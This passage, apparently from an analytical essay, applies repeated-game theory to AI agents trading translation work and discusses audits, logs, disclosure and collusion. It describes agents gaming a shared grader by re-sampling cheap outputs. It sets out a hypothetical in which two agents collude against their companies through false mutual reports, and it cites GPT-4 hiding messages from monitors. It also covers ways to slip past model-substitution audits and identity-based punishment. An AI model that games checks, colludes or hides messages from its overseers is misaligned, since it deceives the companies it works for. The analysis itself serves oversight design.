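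Showing models their earlier choices did not make them choose randomly. When Foster asked for one letter a third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected by chance. If an agent forgave this regularly, a partner who recognised the pattern could wait until forgiveness was due and then cheat.

Even an agent that randomises correctly can't easily prove it, because its partner sees only the results. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) prove in *Test-then-Punish* that sufficiently patient players can use statistical tests to enforce an agreed mixture of actions. The paper's definition of equilibrium lets players ignore very rare histories. Software might keep to a probability more steadily than people do, but that is conjecture. Even if it did, its owner would have no financial reason to choose 0.23 over another number.

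### Agents built on the same model

If two agents misread events in the same way, their private signals become almost public, but a simple trigger strategy would need those signals to agree often. In the trading case, an agent that receives a poor job in the first exchange should start punishing under grim trigger only if there is at least a 59 per cent chance that its partner also received one. With independent errors the chance is 10 per cent, and raising it to 59 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.55 between the agents' errors.

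Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

The theory depends on how likely one agent is to err given that the other has, which this number doesn't measure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a closer measure, which counts shared wrong answers among cases where at least one model is wrong. But models in these tests answer the same questions, while the trading agents judge different work. It is still conjecture that a shared model would make the agents' signals almost public.

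A shared model could have a more direct effect. If A's agent checks its translations with the same model that B's agent uses to grade them, A's agent can predict the grade before sending its work, so B's signal is no longer private.

### Cheating that looks like noise

An agent that can predict its partner's grade can also cheat more effectively. It could run the small model three times and send the first translation that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.48³ = 0.89, almost the same as the large model's 0.90. B loses nothing if the grader measures exactly what B values, but if the grader misses some faults, A's agent is selecting translations whose faults B's agent can't detect.

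Companies that sell access to language models can similarly charge for one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tests a method for catching sellers who do this for a tenth of requests. The auditor looks for answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. Honest sellers use different settings, which can also make answers look unusual, so the method first corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch.

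With 200 requests, the method caught between 0 and 100 per cent of simulated cheats, depending on the substitute and the type of request. It caught at least 99 per cent in half of the 16 settings, and wrongly flagged ordinary honest sellers at most 7 per cent of the time. Two earlier tests caught none in the main settings where the company compared them. In one setting, the new method caught 69 per cent of substitutions when the older model came from an outside provider but none when it came from the developer's own platform, so a cheat who knew this would use the developer's platform.

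In the trading case, using the small model for a tenth of 200 jobs saves $100. A penalty of about $340 would deter this if a test caught it 33 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged honest agents 3.5 per cent of the time, as in the method's hardest short-answer setting, but no penalty would be large enough if the test never caught it.

### How long an identity lasts

Generous tit-for-tat in the trading case requires δ to be at least 0.69, so a relationship needs to last only a little over three exchanges on average. Agents that trade many times a day could easily complete that many between software updates. But language models may not respond to the length of a relationship. In *CoopEval* (2026), changing the probability of another round made no difference to their cooperation.

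A larger problem is that a cheat may be able to start again under a new name. Suppose partners drop any agent after its first poor job, and a new identity has a fixed price. A cheat has to buy a new identity after 48 per cent of jobs and an honest agent after 10 per cent, so the price must be at least $5/0.38, or about $13, to deter cheating. Honest agents then pay about $1.30 per exchange, which again leaves them with 0.906. If new identities are free, the scheme does not deter cheating. *CoopEval* also found that models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. If agents in real markets behaved this way, a new identity would be an advantage.

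Several designs give agents a verifiable identity. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an agent's identifier is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. In simulation, this stopped every attack by outsiders without credentials, compared with 20 per cent with no defence. A key lets an agent recognise a partner it has dealt with before, but the partner can easily generate a new key and return under a new identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes linking agents to a person or company, which is harder to replace.

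An agent can keep the same name while the model behind it changes. *AgentDID* (2026) therefore includes the model and its tools in an agent's credentials, and lets partners test the agent's current state separately. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard yet covers the whole process of delegating authority to an agent.

### Many agents

Cooperation is harder to sustain among many agents if a marketplace publishes only their average quality, because one cheat among 1,000 agents barely changes the average. The theorem of Pai and colleagues covers this situation. The number of agents isn't a problem if each keeps trading with the same partner, because each signal is about one agent.

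Cooperation is even harder to sustain when agents constantly change partners. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves that if only the recipient sees what an agent did, and the two never meet again, defection is the only equilibrium. The paper proposes gossip between language-model agents as a remedy.

### Logs, audits, transcripts and disclosure

Common signals help in a different way from more accurate ones. Suppose A's and B's agents can both see the quality of both jobs, with the same noise as before. They can agree to use the small model for two exchanges after any poor job and then return to the large one. This gives them only 0.755, but each agent strictly prefers to follow the plan, and neither has to randomise.

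Now suppose an auditor checks a random 4 per cent of jobs, determines exactly which model did each one, and tells both companies. An agent caught cheating loses nine future exchanges on average, worth $126 in total, and a 4 per cent risk of that loss just outweighs the $5 saved by cheating. Honest agents are never punished, so they get the full payoff of 1 before paying for the audit.

| | Lowers the error rate? | Makes signals common? |
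|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | If an outsider keeps them | If both companies can read them |
| Third-party audit | If the auditor is accurate | If the auditor reports to both |
| Shared transcripts | Not by themselves | Mostly |
| Disclosed code | If partners can check that it is the code in use | If both disclose it |
| Disclosed reasoning | Doubtful | If both can read it |

A signed log shows that nobody has altered its entries, but A's agent could leave out the jobs it gave to the small model. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures on the entries an agent submits can't establish that it did nothing else. The paper also cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications. A log kept by the software running the agent revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. With so few cases, even the outside log could miss about one in ten.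 *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiver issue receipts, so the supplier could not hide a delivery by leaving it out of its own log. A receiver could still lie about quality, which brings back the problem of honest reporting.

Audits have already found large discrepancies. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models offered by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of medical questions correctly through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. About ten questions with known answers would usually be enough to detect a gap that large. The identity checks are probabilistic, and these resellers are probably less reliable than ordinary business partners. Of the 17 resellers the team identified, 15 were run by people without a transparent identity and four had closed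 by the time of writing.

AI auditors can share the faults of the agents they check. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. Using several auditors may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

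A shared transcript gives both agents the same record, but different models may interpret it differently. This is almost-public monitoring, so the agents should use strategies that depend only on recent exchanges. Someone also has to maintain the transcript. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the system that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping records consistent across organisations. Two companies trading directly may have no such operator.

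Disclosing code could go further, because a partner could read it or run it to see what the agent will do. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that this kind of transparency can build trust in theory but had not been used in practice. The partner has to know that the disclosed code is the code being run, but a company might claim to run one agent while using another. Disclosure can also help an opponent exploit an agent. In Foster's game, an opponent who knew how often a model chose each action could gain about 4 to 14 per cent against four of the six models, even when the models had the random-number tool.

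An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it will act. Foster read samples of reasoning from three models. All three worked out the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for choosing a single action. A partner who read only the calculation would expect the model to randomise.

### When monitoring helps agents collude

The methods that would help A and B detect careless work could also help competitors detect secret price cuts. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Petrol prices are easy to see, so the algorithms had the kind of information that shared logs could provide in other markets.

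Agents might also collude against the companies that use them. Suppose A and B rate their agents on how little they spend and on their partners' reports on their work. Both agents could use the small model and always report that the other's work was good. Each would depend on the other's false reports, and a record that only the agents could read would help them continue. This example is conjecture, but Hammond and colleagues point out that many safety methods rely on one AI system checking another and could fail if the two colluded. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, sent hidden messages undetected 26 per cent of the time.

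But withholding records doesn't guarantee competition. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms reached high prices when they could see only the market price. Records can also help investigators, as the lysine cartel's scorecards did. Without any monitoring, A and B would lose the benefits of honest trade.

It matters who can see each record. B needs to know the quality of the translations it buys, but not what A charges other customers. An auditor could confirm which model A used without revealing A's prices. Hammond and colleagues call for monitoring methods that protect privacy. The agents' companies should also be able to read the records, to prevent the agents from colluding against them.

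Publishing only the totals for a large market would make it harder for competitors to detect each other's price cuts. Delaying detailed figures could backfire, because Compte proved, as did Abreu and colleagues, that less frequent information can make cooperation easier to sustain, and their results also apply to cartels. Hammond and colleagues cite one study in which restricting sellers to a coarser set of prices hindered collusion, but they found few tests of such measures, all in narrow economic settings.
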